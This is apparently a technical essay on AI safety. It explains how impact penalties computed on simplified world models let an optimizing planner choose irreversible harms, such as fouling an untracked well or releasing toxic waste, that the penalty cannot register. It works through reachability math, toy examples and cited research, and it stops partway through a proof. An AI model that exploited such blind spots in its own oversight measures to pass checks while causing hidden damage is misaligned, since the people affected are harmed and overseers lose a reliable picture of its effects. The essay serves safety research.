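# How optimizers hide irreversible effects in the gap between abstract and concrete states

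## Impact penalties and simplified world models

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI planner's reward when its plan changes the world more than the task requires or closes off options that were open before. A planner here is any procedure that looks for the highest-scoring actions, whether by search, learning or proof. To compute the penalty, the designer needs a world model, which describes how actions change the world, and every usable world model leaves something out. A *hidden effect* is permanent damage that a plan does to something the model leaves out. When this happens, the penalty is small or zero, and the plan scores as harmless.

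### The vase and the omelette

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot can also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. More generally, an objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimizes it may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task.

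One way out is to penalize change as such. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, since they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people want. A flat ban on irreversible change goes too far, though. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set the vase beside an omelette. An agent can walk round a vase at the cost of a little time, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a strict rule against irreversible steps would forbid the omelette however large the reward for it. They therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward:

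$$\text{score}_t = r(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) - \beta \, d(s_t; s'_t)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_{t-1}$ in state $s_{t-1}$. The function $d$ measures how far the resulting state $s_t$ deviates from a *baseline* state $s'_t$, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty weight $\beta$ sets how much the deviation counts against the task. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

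Most proposals in the field fit this formula. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses it to separate the designer's choices of baseline, deviation measure and weight. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form, scoring an action by its outcome minus $\beta$ times its rate of harm relative to a reference action. One example it gives is the choice between surgery and a less invasive treatment.

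### States, reachability and baselines

This literature describes the world as a Markov decision process with a set of states $S$, each a full description of the situation, and a set of actions $A$. A transition function $p(z \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $z$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Most authors also assume a "noop" action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

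Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma_r$ is below 1, distant states count as less reachable than near ones. If it equals 1, $R$ is simply the best chance of ever getting from $x$ to $y$. An irreversible effect is a change after which the agent can no longer reach some state that it could have reached otherwise.

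Choosing a baseline is difficult. The obvious candidate is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent's help. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a customer is about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that must preserve the options of the starting state has a reason to take the dish away. An *inaction baseline* removes that reason because it is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing since the start, and the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But with this baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt may take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

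*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent then has no reason to put the vase back. But suppose a robot opens the front door on its way to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase in the hall unless the robot closes the door again. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the stepwise penalty gives the robot no reason to close the door. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) used this example to argue for returning to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode. Lindner and colleagues regard the matter as unsolved.

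Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, and point out that doing nothing at the wheel of a moving car is unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as whatever happens by default, good or bad, because the agent did not cause it. In both views, the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this from a standard for judging performance.

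### Measuring lost options

A simple deviation measure would ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It fails as soon as the task itself requires something irreversible: the way back is gone, the penalty is already at its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues put in its place, averages the loss over all states:

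$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

For each state $s$, the formula measures how much less reachable $s$ is from the agent's current state than from the baseline, and counts zero if $s$ is equally or more reachable.

Suppose a robot has to empty a waste tank. It can pump the waste into a truck, which is slow, or open a drain and let the waste run into the ground, which is quick but permanently fouls the groundwater. It can refill the tank at any time by opening an inlet. There are four states, since the tank can be full or empty and the groundwater clean or fouled. If the robot does nothing, the tank stays full and the groundwater clean, and the robot can still reach all four states. The same is true after it uses the truck, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the penalty is 0. After it uses the drain, it can reach only the two states with fouled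 groundwater, so the penalty is $(1+1+0+0)/4 = 1/2$. If using the drain earns a reward of 10 and using the truck earns 8, and the penalty is applied once, the drain scores $10 - \beta/2$ and the truck scores higher whenever $\beta$ is greater than 4.

*Attainable utility*, the measure of Turner and colleagues, asks how well the agent could still do at a range of other goals. The designer supplies $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which may even be random. If $V_k$ is the best value the agent could achieve on the $k$-th of them, the penalty is the average change in these values:

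$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big|V_k(s_t) - V_k(s'_t)\big|$$

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being shut down improves its prospects on every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover this.

The *future-task reward* of Krakovna and colleagues is a bonus where the other measures are fines. The agent earns more the faster it could reach a randomly drawn goal state after the current task, but only up to what a reference agent could manage from the baseline state. If the world is deterministic, the bonus for goal $i$ is proportional to

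$$\min\big(V_i(s),\, V_i(s')\big) = V_i(s') - \max\big(V_i(s') - V_i(s),\, 0\big)$$

where $V_i$ is the discounted value of reaching the goal. The first term on the right depends only on the baseline. The second is the loss that relative reachability charges for, so the two methods give the agent the same incentives.

The family resemblance is no accident. In their 2018 paper Krakovna and colleagues wrote relative reachability and attainable utility as cases of one formula, and the identity above brings in the future-task reward, at least for deterministic worlds:

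$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

The index $x$ runs over states to reach or rewards to earn, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ keeps either the losses or the absolute changes. Each method computes a list of values from the current state and a corresponding list from the baseline, then compares them. If the lists agree, the penalty is zero, however much the two states differ in other ways. The values also describe the agent's own prospects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about protecting others from harm, criticizes attainable utility and future tasks because the futures they protect are the agent's options.

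### Why the model is smaller than the world

Relative reachability sums over every state, and each term needs the reachability of that state from wherever the agent might be, so the computation covers all pairs of states. A world with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not tractable for anything more complex than gridworlds, which are toy worlds laid out on a small grid, and they suggest using a set of representative states. The exact version of their future-task method ran out of memory on a grid puzzle with three boxes and three coins.

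In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended attainable utility preservation from gridworlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. They did this by using a neural network to compress the agent's 25-by-25-cell view of the board into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward.

Chaotic environments give designers a reason to simplify the world model besides saving computation. Almost any movement in such an environment alters the details of the future, so a penalty on changes in fine detail is large for every action. The agent then does nothing, or the designer lowers the penalty's weight until real damage also goes largely unpenalized. According to Lindner and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had earlier recommended describing states in coarser features for this reason. Lindner and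 colleagues add that chaos can show up in coarse features too, and that an advanced system might do better by changing its own features, in which case the designer no longer controls how coarse they are.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) formally defines an abstraction map as a function $\phi: S \to S_\phi$ that assigns each concrete state $s$, the full description, to an abstract state $\phi(s)$. All the concrete states with the same $\phi(s)$ form a *cell*, and the model treats them as one. Often $\phi$ drops a feature of the world, which is then an *untracked variable*. A model of the waste tank that records the tank's level but omits groundwater groups four concrete states into two cells, "full" and "empty".

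To plan with cells, a planner needs transitions between them. Abel obtains these by averaging. Each concrete state $s$ in a cell $c$ gets a weight $w(s)$, the weights in a cell add up to 1, and the probability of moving from cell $c$ to cell $c'$ is

$$p_\phi(c' \mid c, a) = \sum_{s \in c} w(s) \sum_{z \in c'} p(z \mid s, a)$$

The resulting model gives every member of a cell the same future, even though their futures in the world may differ. It blends those futures using weights that someone has to choose.

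Abel's example is an agent that has to walk down a wide hallway to the exit. Its sideways position doesn't affect the best route, so $\phi$ can merge all positions that are equally far along. The resulting model is wrong in detail but works well for finding the exit. If there is a vase against the left-hand wall, sideways position still doesn't matter for reaching the exit, but it does affect whether the agent hits the vase. Abel judges an abstraction by how much value the agent loses on the original problem. That is the natural test if the reward in that problem covers everything that matters, but impact penalties exist because it doesn't. An abstraction can therefore lose no value and still drop the variables the penalty was meant to protect. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that such penalties may be very sensitive to how the state is represented. For example, a spinning fan can count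 as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation.

### Proofs about a model

A safety proof still depends on a model of the world. *Guaranteed safe AI*, a family of approaches that David Dalrymple and colleagues formalized in 2024, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification. The proof applies only to the world model. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that if the model is wrong in the relevant place, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic in reality. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda, but concedes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to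 construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a symbolic abstraction for verification side by side, and cites work in which the abstraction's error can be measured. The British research agency ARIA has backed the general idea with £59m for a programme in which, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, fleets of AI agents would model and verify critical systems.

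A more accurate model helps, but Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors in the model's state or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. Accuracy is usually averaged over many situations, whereas a planner seeks out the ones that score highest. What happens when a strong planner optimizes against a penalty computed on $\phi(s)$ instead of $s$?

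## How an irreversible change drops out of the score

An impact penalty computed with an abstraction map $\phi$ compares two lists of values, one for the current state $s_t$ and one for the baseline state $s'_t$. It takes these values from the cells $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s'_t)$. If both states fall in the same cell, the lists are identical and the penalty is zero, however the states themselves differ.

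### The zero-penalty proof

On cells instead of concrete states, the general formula of Krakovna and colleagues becomes

$$d_\phi(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(\hat V_x(\phi(s'_t)) - \hat V_x(\phi(s_t))\big)$$

where $\hat V_x(c)$ is the value of cell $c$ in the abstract model, and $x$ runs over abstract states to reach or over rewards that depend only on the abstract state. Suppose $s_t$ and $s'_t$ both lie in cell $c$. Then every difference in the sum is $\hat V_x(c) - \hat V_x(c) = 0$. The function $f$ is either $\max(d, 0)$ or $|d|$, and both are zero at zero. Every term vanishes, so $d_\phi = 0$.

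The argument holds for any weights, any discount factor and any number of auxiliary rewards, and even for poor value estimates, as long as the estimates depend only on the cell. Increasing the penalty weight $\beta$ doesn't help, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. The future-task bonus has the same gap. For two states in one cell, $\min(V_i(s), V_i(s'))$ is the baseline value, so the agent collects the full bonus.

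The measured loss in concrete states can be close to the maximum. If the agent could reach all $|S|$ concrete states from the baseline and can now reach only its current state, concrete relative reachability is $(|S|-1)/|S|$. But abstract relative reachability is zero if the baseline and current states share a cell.

Sharing a cell is sufficient for a zero penalty but not necessary. One way to get from the current cell $c$ to some cell $x$ is to return to the baseline cell $c'$ and go on from there, so

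$$R_\phi(c; x) \;\ge\; R_\phi(c; c')\, R_\phi(c'; x)$$

The loss for each $x$ is therefore at most $1 - R_\phi(c; c')$, and so is the average over all $x$. If reachability is undiscounted and the abstract model contains a sure way back to the baseline cell, abstract relative reachability is zero. This holds whether or not the way back exists in the world.

Effects can therefore be hidden in three ways. First, the agent may make a *one-way change inside a cell*, such as pushing a box into a corner when its coarse map has a single entry for a box near the corner and a box jammed into it. Second, it may make a one-way change in an *untracked variable* alone. This always happens inside a cell, so it is a special case of the first way, though probably the most common one. Third, the agent may end up in a different cell from the baseline with a *false return path*, which exists in the abstract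 model but not from the agent's concrete state.

### A well that the model leaves out

In the earlier version of the waste-tank example, the truck did no lasting damage. Disposal usually uses something up, though, so suppose that the truck needs a sealed container that it can fill only once, and that drained waste ends up in a nearby well. The tank is full or empty, the container new or used, and the well clean or fouled, which makes eight states. The robot has three actions besides doing nothing:

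- "Truck" works if the tank is full and the container new. It empties the tank and uses up the container for good.
- "Dump" works if the tank is full. It empties the tank and fouls the well for good.
- "Refill" fills an empty tank and changes nothing else.

The robot starts with a full tank, a new container and a clean well. If it does nothing, none of these change, so the starting state is also the baseline. The table lists the states the robot can reach from the start and after each way of emptying the tank.

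| Tank, container, well | From the start | After truck | After dump |
|---|---|---|---|
| full, new, clean | yes | no | no |
| empty, new, clean | no | no | no |
| full, used, clean | yes | yes | no |
| empty, used, clean | yes | yes | no |
| full, new, fouled | yes | no | yes |
| empty, new, fouled | yes | no | yes |
| full, used, fouled | yes | yes | yes |
| empty, used, fouled | yes | yes | yes |

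At the start, the robot can reach seven of the eight states. It can't reach the state with an empty tank, a new container and a clean well, because each way of emptying the tank spoils either the container or the well. After either plan, the robot can reach four states and has lost three, so both plans have a penalty of $3/8$ with $\gamma_r = 1$.

Now leave the well out of the model. The eight concrete states fall into four cells:

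| Tank, container | From the start | After truck | After dump |
|---|---|---|---|
| full, new | yes | no | yes |
| empty, new | yes | no | yes |
| full, used | yes | yes | yes |
| empty, used | yes | yes | yes |

The truck's penalty has now gone up from $3/8$ to $2/4$, while the dump's penalty is 0, so the score no longer counts the fouled well. One of the two abstract states that the truck loses is "empty, new", which the robot can reach only by dumping. Half of the truck's penalty is therefore for losing a state that the robot could never have reached with the well still clean.

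Right after the dump, the tank is empty, so the robot is not in the baseline cell. The penalty is still zero because refilling leads back to "full, new". Setting $\gamma_r = 0.9$ raises the dump's penalty to about 0.07 because of the extra step, compared with 0.48 for the truck. Once the robot refills the tank, it is back in the baseline cell, and its penalty is exactly zero by the proof above. In the full model with the same discount, the two plans again tie, with a penalty of about 0.34 each.

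Weighting some states more than others can break the tie between the well and the container only if the model includes the well. Relative reachability gives all states equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, since people often value some states much more than others. In the eight-state model, such weights could make the penalty for the dump as large as it should be. In the four-state model, no weights can do this, because the dump leaves all four states as reachable as before, and any weighted average of zero losses is zero. Attainable utility has the same problem, because no reward defined on these four states can depend on the well.

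A standard method for simplifying planning problems would lead a designer to track the container but not the well. The algorithm in Dearden and Boutilier's *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning* deletes variables that have a negligible effect on the value of a state or plan, but keeps any variable that can influence one already judged relevant. If the reward is for emptying the tank, the tank's level is relevant, and so is the container, because the truck needs a new container to empty the tank. The well affects neither the reward nor any later action, so the algorithm deletes it. A looser variant also ignores unlikely effects.

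Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) write in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that such omissions are common, since in many cases an agent's state representation may contain only the features relevant to its task. They note that attainable utility and the future-task method assume a representation good enough to calculate the deviations, so neither directly applies where the representation doesn't match the environment. Their survey also lists both of Krakovna and colleagues' methods as suited to side effects the agent can observe.

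The four-state model predicts the tank and the container perfectly after every action, because the well doesn't affect either of them. A designer who tested the model against data on those two variables would find no error, however much data there was.

### A way back that does not exist

As an example of a false return path, suppose the robot can push and pull a box. The box can be in the open (position $a$), by the wall but still retrievable ($b$), or stuck in the corner ($c$). The robot can move it from $a$ to $b$, from $b$ back to $a$, and from $b$ to $c$. The robot can therefore get the box to all three positions from $a$, but only to $c$ from $c$. If the baseline is $a$ and the robot pushes the box into the corner, the box can no longer reach two of the three positions, so undiscounted relative reachability is $2/3$.

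If the abstraction merges $b$ and $c$ into one cell, "at the wall", the abstract model contains a move from $a$ to this cell and, because the robot can pull the box back from $b$, a move from the cell to $a$. When the robot pushes the box from $a$ through $b$ to $c$, the box ends up in a cell with a way back, so the abstract penalty is 0. With a stepwise baseline, which compares $b$ with $c$ for the last push, the penalty for that push is also 0 because the one-way change happens inside a single cell.

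With the box in the corner, the robot cannot return to $a$. In the tank example, it can return to the cell "full, new" after dumping the waste, but the state it reaches in that cell has a fouled well.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar case in a gridworld with no merging. The agent could take the shortest path to the goal by pushing a box into a corner, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the side. The agent without a penalty took the shorter path, while agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the longer one under all three baselines. The states in this gridworld recorded the box's exact position, which the merge above discards.

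The false path comes from the rule for drawing links between cells. *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (Isaza, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier path planner, PR LRTS, that links two clusters whenever a single action connects some state in one to some state in the other. This is harmless in PR LRTS because its clusters are cliques, meaning the agent can get from any state in a cluster to any other in one action, so it can always reach the state where a link begins. The cell containing $b$ and $c$ is not a clique, since the agent can't get from $c$ to $b$. For their own planner, Isaza and colleagues wanted a link only if the agent can cross reliably from every state in the cluster, at about the same cost.

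Researchers who verify software and hardware have names for the two rules. A *may-transition* links two cells if some member of the first can reach the second, and a *must-transition* links them if every member can. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) explains that, for a standard branching-time logic, researchers use must-transitions to confirm that some path exists and may-transitions to confirm that all paths have a property. A reachability penalty depends on whether some path back exists, so computing it over may-transitions uses the wrong kind of link.

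In verification, the errors that may-transitions introduce are usually safe. *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) gives the example of a traffic-light controller that should always return to "stop" eventually. If the abstraction omits the light's colour, the model contains a path on which the light never returns to "stop". The real controller has no such path, so the verifier raises a false alarm. The abstraction keeps all the real behaviours and only adds some that don't exist, so an engineer trying to prove that nothing bad can happen loses some time. But when an impact penalty is computed from the model, an extra behaviour may be a way back that doesn't really exist, and it then cancels the penalty for real damage.

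Averaging over the cell, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) do in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, looks like a reasonable compromise between the two rules, but it doesn't remove the problem. Give $b$ and $c$ a weight of $1/2$ each. A pull then succeeds from $b$ and fails from $c$, so in the abstract model it moves the box to $a$ with probability $1/2$ and otherwise leaves it in the cell. The chance that $n$ pulls in a row all fail is $(1/2)^n$, which goes to zero, and the undiscounted reachability of $a$ is

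$$R_\phi = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 1$$

The penalty is still 0. Any positive weight on $b$ gives the same answer, even one in a million, because the robot can go on trying. With a discount factor of 0.9 the delay counts for something:

$$R_\phi = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n (0.9)^n = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

The true value from the corner is 0. The abstract penalty is about 0.09, while the concrete penalty with the same discount is about 0.63, seven times as much.

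The averaged model wrongly redraws the box's position from the weights at every step, as if the box might have moved out of the corner in the meantime. In the world, the first pull works if the box is at $b$, and no pull ever works if it is at $c$. This kind of modeling error shows up in data. Someone who watched the robot pull at a box in the corner would see far more failures in a row than independent draws would produce, whereas observations of the tank and the container contain no evidence of the well.

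Work on classical planning gives some idea of how often simplified models contain false paths. Many planners estimate the distance to a goal by ignoring everything that actions make false. If driving uses up fuel, the simplified model lets the truck keep driving on fuel it has already burned. A *dead end* is a state from which the goal can't be reached, and it is *unrecognized* if the simplified model still contains a plan. In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2011) proved that 24 of 30 benchmark domains have no unrecognized dead ends. In the others, he constructed cases where a planner could go arbitrarily far through unrecognized dead ends.

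The result of 24 out of 30 concerns only the goal of the task. Hoffmann calls a state space "harmless" if the planner cannot undo some steps but can still reach the goal from every state. The waste tank is harmless in this sense because the robot can always empty it again by dumping. An impact penalty has to be right about whether each state is reachable, and a simplification that works well for one goal can be wrong about many other states.

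### Effects that arrive late

An untracked change may eventually affect something the model tracks. Suppose the model of the tank includes the town's tap water but still leaves out the well, and fouled water takes 50 steps to seep from the well to the taps. The dump now has an effect that the penalty could in principle measure.

Krakovna and colleagues found that a stepwise penalty can miss delayed effects even when the states are complete. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact when the penalty compares the current state with the baseline. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch such effects, they use *inaction rollouts*, which run both states forward with the agent doing nothing and compare the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step, which leaves out anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna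 and colleagues instead take a discounted sum over all later steps, weighting the values $k$ steps ahead by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$.

Whether this works for the well depends on where the rollouts run. If they run in the abstract model, neither contains any pollution, so the tap water stays clean however long they last. There, rollouts that start from the same cell are identical, so the zero-penalty proof applies to them too. If the designer runs them in a detailed simulator and applies $\phi$ to the results, the tap water does turn foul. But a permanent loss that begins 50 steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^{50}$ of its full weight, about half a percent for $\gamma = 0.9$, and a single comparison 20 steps ahead misses it.

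Business software has many chains of this kind. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, built a test environment on the ServiceNow platform with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are programs that run automatically when a record changes. In one example, an AI agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee. The employee now has more than three items, so a workflow lowers their security clearance by one level. A second workflow then takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance. The agent receives only a message that the assignment succeeded. When Gupta and colleagues gave agents a log of every database change, task success rose by up to seven times.

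These changes are mostly reversible and the benchmark has no impact penalty, so it is evidence about how much ordinary tool responses leave out, not about penalties themselves. But automated checks can miss hidden changes in much the same way as a penalty can. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, used this benchmark to test a system that turns company policies into code and checks every action before it runs. They point out that even a correct check can give the wrong result if the state it receives is wrong. In their example, assigning an asset to an employee silently changes the asset's priority, and a later transfer that looks permissible then breaks the rules. A hidden effect may show up only several steps after the action that caused it, when several earlier actions could explain it.

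### What people believe

Almost every model leaves out certain variables, such as people's beliefs. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, define an epistemic side effect as a change in what people or other agents know or believe that the AI system's objective doesn't explicitly specify. Reward functions usually depend on the state of the environment, not on anyone's beliefs. An AI system can create a false belief by giving wrong information or by changing something while nobody is looking. It can cause ignorance by moving things to unknown places. It can also do harm by creating true beliefs, for example by giving away a surprise party.

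Klassen and colleagues tested this in a small simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal and leaves. Then a person who has not watched the robot and cannot see into closed cupboards comes in. They compared three versions of the robot. The standard one considers only its own task. The second also considers the person's future reward, but assumes that the person can see everything. The third works out that reward from what the person has observed. The table shows how much worse off each version leaves the person.

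| Situation | Standard robot | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that accounts for what the person has observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person needs the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person needs the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Person needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Floor is wet, with a warning sign in the robot's way | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Expired food in a cupboard that the robot may leave open | −8 | −8 | 0 |

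The wet floor is the clearest case. The robot's shortest route knocks over the sign, and the person then walks in, assumes the floor is dry and slips. The robot in the middle column is meant to take the person's reward into account, but it still knocks over the sign because, in its model, the person can see the water and doesn't need the sign. Only the third robot goes around the sign, which lowers its own reward by 2. In the last case, the third robot closes the cupboard so that the person doesn't find and eat the expired food.

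A penalty on lost options would do little here. While the robot is still in the kitchen, it can put the dishes back or stand the sign up again, so under undiscounted relative reachability the penalty for moving either would be zero. The lasting damage comes later, through what the person does. Some changes of belief are themselves irreversible. Once the birthday guest knows about the party, the robot can't make it a surprise again.

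The experiment is small, and Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand. Their method also has no explicit variable for beliefs, so it discourages a false belief only as far as the belief lowers the person's expected reward. Adding such a variable would be harder than adding a well to the model of the tank, because an engineer can test the water in a well, while beliefs are largely unobservable. Tracking them would require a model of how people form beliefs, and that model would also leave things out.

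## Why a planner comes to prefer hidden effects

The four-state model of the waste tank records the tank and the container but not the well, so the planner cannot represent a fouled well. It may still dump the waste, by accident, out of indifference or under pressure. It dumps by accident if it chooses at random or for reasons unrelated to the score. It dumps out of indifference if dumping is the better way to do the task anyway and the penalty, which should have stopped it, has no effect. It dumps under pressure if it would have used the truck without the penalty, but the penalty makes the truck score worse.

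Accidents are probably the smallest worry in a large system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but a very capable agent with a slightly wrong objective causes a catastrophe. One example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Acting at random, it may cause small hiccups, but it would need real skill even to get a code change accepted. The tank example is too small to show this, because a robot that picks one of two plans at random fouls the well half the time. When damaging plans are rare, a random choice seldom picks one, but a planner will pick one if it scores highest.

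A planner can come to prefer hidden effects without intending to deceive anyone. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a designer adds a penalty to rule out a bad plan, and the search moves to the most similar plan that the penalty doesn't cover. For example, an early chess program might keep moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some odd reason. If the programmer forbids that move, the program may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. According to the article, this is likely wherever the options are too many and too varied for the designer to check. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a programmer can list every square and be sure that no substitute for the centre remains.

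A commenter on that page replied that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes one thing and excludes bad solutions with ad hoc penalties. Impact penalties are supposed to avoid this criticism because they cover lost options in general rather than a list of forbidden acts. But a penalty computed on an abstraction covers only the losses that the abstraction can represent, so the designer still partly has to list what to penalize.

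### The weight at which the robot switches

Suppose the truck now earns a reward of 10 and the dump earns 9, and the penalty applies once, when the tank is empty. Without a penalty, the robot uses the truck. In the four-state model with $\gamma_r = 1$, the truck has a penalty of $1/2$ and the dump has none, so the scores are

$$\text{truck: } 10 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}, \qquad \text{dump: } 9, \qquad \text{nothing: } 0$$

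The dump scores higher once $\beta$ exceeds 2. Its score doesn't depend on $\beta$, so the robot never chooses to do nothing, however large $\beta$ is. In the eight-state model, which includes the well, both plans have a penalty of $3/8$, so the truck scores 1 more than the dump at every $\beta$. The robot chooses the truck until $\beta$ reaches $80/3$, or about 26.7, and then does nothing.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Penalty computed without the well | Penalty computed with the well |
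|---|---|---|
| below 2 | truck | truck |
| 2 to 26.7 | dump | truck |
| above 26.7 | dump | nothing |

For any two plans $A$ and $B$, where $A$ has both the higher reward and the higher abstract penalty, the planner switches from $A$ to $B$ at

$$\beta^* = \frac{r_A - r_B}{d_\phi(A) - d_\phi(B)}$$

This formula does not include the real damage from either plan. If the hidden plan is almost as good at the task, the numerator is small and a light penalty is enough to cause the switch. The same formula describes a penalty that works as intended, as in the first version of the tank, where the robot switched from the drain to the truck at $\beta = 4$. The penalty makes the robot give up some reward to avoid a loss that the model records, and whether this helps depends on what the other plan does to everything the model does not record.

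Discounting changes the numbers but not the pattern. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the abstract penalties are about 0.48 and 0.07, and the robot switches to dumping at a weight of about 2.5. The dump now has a small penalty, so the robot does eventually stop, at a weight of about 133. If the model included the well, the robot would stop at about 30.

These numbers make the weight hard to tune. According to Lindner and colleagues, designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent behaves as desired. They warn that a fixed step size may jump straight from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. The problem is different in the tank example. At $\beta = 100$, the robot empties the tank with no measured side effects, so a designer who looks only at the tank and the container has no reason to lower the weight further. The robot uses the truck only at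 weights below 2, where the penalty doesn't affect its behavior.

Adjusting the weight automatically may not help either. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by replacing the fixed weight with one calibrated during operation, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. These guarantees depend on what counts as a violation. Even if an inspector tests the well and reports the pollution, a calibration rule that raised $\beta$ after each report would keep the robot dumping, because a higher weight leads to more harm in this example.

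### Waste by the tonne

Lindner and colleagues' example of a chemical plant shows the same pressure with a more natural abstraction. An AI system controls the plant and earns a reward for its rate of production. It can choose among reactions that produce different mixes of waste. The designer adds a penalty for the mass of waste released, compared with a baseline in which the plant is not running. The system then has a reason to choose a reaction with high output and little waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would release only harmless gases such as oxygen.

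In this example, $\phi$ keeps the total mass of the waste and discards its composition. Suppose one reaction releases 10 tonnes of oxygen a day, another releases 1 tonne of poison, and production is worth 100 a day with either. Because the rewards are equal, the threshold is zero, and any positive weight makes the poison reaction a better choice than the oxygen reaction. At a weight above 100, the plant shuts down. This agrees with the conclusion of Lindner and colleagues that tuning does not solve the problem here.

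They use the plant to argue that a deviation measure has to distinguish harmful changes from neutral and good ones, and they suggest doing this through the choice of value functions. This requires the model to include toxicity, because a value function defined on mass alone gives a tonne of poison and a tonne of oxygen the same value.

### Attributes that nobody mentioned

The tank and the plant are invented cases with two plans each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world by $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ increases strictly in every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost function $C$ also increases strictly in every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. A robot changes the world bit by bit to maximize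 a proxy utility, which increases strictly in only $J < L$ of the attributes. The other attributes are *unmentioned*.

Their Theorem 1 states that if the robot's optimization settles at some state $s^*$, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. To prove it, suppose that some unmentioned attribute $k$ is still above its minimum. Lowering it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ frees resources, because $C$ increases in every attribute. The robot can spend them on raising a mentioned attribute $j$ by some $\delta > 0$. The new state,

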